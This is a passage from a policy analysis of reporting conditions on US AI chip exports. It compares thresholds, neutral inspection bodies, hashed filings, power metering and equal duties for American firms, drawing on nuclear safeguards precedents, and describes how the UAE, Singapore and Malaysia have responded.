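Some governments object to another state deciding at all whether they get chips. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) says that the licenses let Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, which could affect the Brazilian government's purchase of a supercomputer. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offers to help with American checks but says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia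 agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepts an American condition on where US companies may send the chips they make in Malaysia, but refuses similar limits on companies from China or other countries. Anwar was talking about manufacturing and investment, so his answer on reports about computing might be different. Joint inspections led by the host country, or a treaty that the host had helped to write, would ease the objection but not remove it, because the supplier would still decide who gets the chips.

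### How far five replies would go

People who favor reporting have several ways to soften it, and each deals with some complaints better than others.

| Reply | What it answers | What it leaves standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher threshold | Filing costs for smaller companies | Trade secrets of the largest developers |
| Filing with a neutral body | Disclosure to a competitor's government | Cost, and fear of spying by inspectors |
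| Encrypted or summary reports | Most trade secrets, customers' identities | Unequal duties, later restrictions |
| Physical measurements only | Remote shutdown, customers' identities | The dates of training runs |
| Equal duties for the supplier's firms | Unequal treatment | Trade secrets, monitoring, cost |

Raising the reporting threshold would make reporting acceptable mainly by reducing the number of companies that have to report. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, BIS expected no more than 15 American companies to have anything to report in 2024. A higher threshold would exempt nearly every chip buyer outside the United States and China. But the companies still reporting would be those with the most valuable secrets, and the supplier would get no reports on models like Kimi K3.

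**A neutral body.** West Germany, Japan and other countries without nuclear weapons raised very similar complaints while negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, because they worried that inspections would expose their nuclear industries to commercial spying. The model agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1972 therefore obliges the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so the documents never leave. A similar clause could let a chip recipient keep its training records in its own building.

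For chips, the neutral body would read the report and tell the supplier only whether the recipient had met the condition. The supplier would have to trust the body's judgment, and recipients would have to trust its staff. Such trust can be misplaced, as in 1999, when US officials acknowledged that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Some smaller countries may still be willing to help build such a body. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compares AI to aviation, where international bodies set standards. Ng mentions a joint call by Singapore, Norway and Finland for practical steps on issues such as reporting safety incidents.

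A recipient could report a range instead of an exact number. If it declares that a run used between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations, a competitor learns only that the run cost between $139 million and $417 million to rent. But the supplier would also know less precisely how much compute was used. If the true figure was 10^26, the recipient could train two more models of the same size without exceeding what it had declared.

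A hash can restore some of that precision. The recipient files the range openly, along with a hash of the exact figure combined with a long random number. Without the random number, anyone could work out the figure on a laptop by hashing every possible value, since a total given to three significant figures between 10^25 and 10^27 has only about 1,800. The recipient can't change the figure later and reveals it only if an auditor asks, so the supplier learns it only when there is a reason to check. The private set intersection that Heim and Egan proposed would give similar protection to customers' names when cloud companies compare their lists.

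These methods keep outsiders from seeing the reported figures, but they don't ensure that the figures are accurate. A recipient that objects to being treated differently from American companies will also object to a duty to report encrypted figures.

Reporting could rely only on physical measurements. A power meter outside the chips can't shut anything down and doesn't record customers' names. This makes it a good answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which could open the meter and inspect it. Two readings a second would be enough for the October 2026 detector, and recipients might reasonably refuse anything much faster. In 2019, Batina and colleagues showed how to work out the structure of a small neural network from the electromagnetic signals of the simple processor running it. Nobody has shown that this works on a cluster of 50,000 H100s, but a probe taking 10 million readings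 a second would not reassure a nervous buyer.

The same meter would reveal when a large training run started and stopped, which developers want to hide. It also can't show who is training the model or what the model is for. A supplier that accepted only physical measurements would lose most of the information in the notice.

**Equal duties.** The nuclear negotiations also offer a precedent for equal duties. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to place American nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, except those with direct significance for national security, to show that the United States was not asking others to accept a commercial disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. Inspectors did not need to check whether the United States was building nuclear weapons, because it was doing so openly. The offer was valuable because American companies would bear the same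 burden as German and Japanese ones.

The US government could make a similar offer on chips by having its own developers file the same form as foreign buyers. It currently has no rule requiring them to report, but the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 could agree to file voluntarily. This would be the easiest response for recipients to verify, since they would only need to see that American companies were filing. It would also be politically awkward for an administration that revoked the domestic reporting rule on its first day in office. Equal treatment would not make the reports any safer, because American and foreign developers would still be filing with the American government.

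Combining these replies would probably work best. A hashed figure filed with a neutral body, under a duty that also covered American companies, would answer the complaints about competitors, customers and unequal treatment fairly well. The fear of later restrictions would remain, because it comes from the supplier's power over the next delivery, and the condition depends on that same power.

### What recipients got for accepting conditions

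The Emirati company G42 has gained the most. It sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Chinese hardware from its data centers, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an assurance agreement that the US and Emirati governments helped shape. The November 2025 approvals, whose reporting terms are unpublished, gave G42 and the Saudi company Humain chip allowances worth about $1.4 billion each, at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for this generation of chip. The two companies probably gave up less than a private developer would, because each has the backing of a wealthy state and neither competes closely with OpenAI or Google to build the best model.

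Singapore's offer of checks has so far led only to talks. On November 17, 2026, it agreed with the US government to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to advanced technology, as Tham reports. Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised its cooperation and said "trustworthy entities" would keep their access, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Helberg also invited Singapore to shape the standard for trusted data centers. Nobody has yet said publicly what an entity must do to count as trustworthy, so a Singaporean company can't tell whether regular reports would be enough.

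Singapore can readily accept checks because few of the chips are there. In 2025 it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most went straight to other countries. Wong has said that Singapore can manage a fall in that trade, and that the government cares more about the chips that local companies and data centers use. A reporting condition would therefore have to apply to the building where the chips run. If it applied where the chips are invoiced, Singapore would be responsible for computing done in other countries.

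Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It has told operators to follow the American rules and ordered its approved projects not to host the blacklisted Megaspeed companies or rent capacity to them. In return, it has asked for the list of chip importers, and Anwar hopes to keep investment from companies such as Nvidia and Google, which has a $15 billion project there. He told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted its chip and electronics industries to develop.
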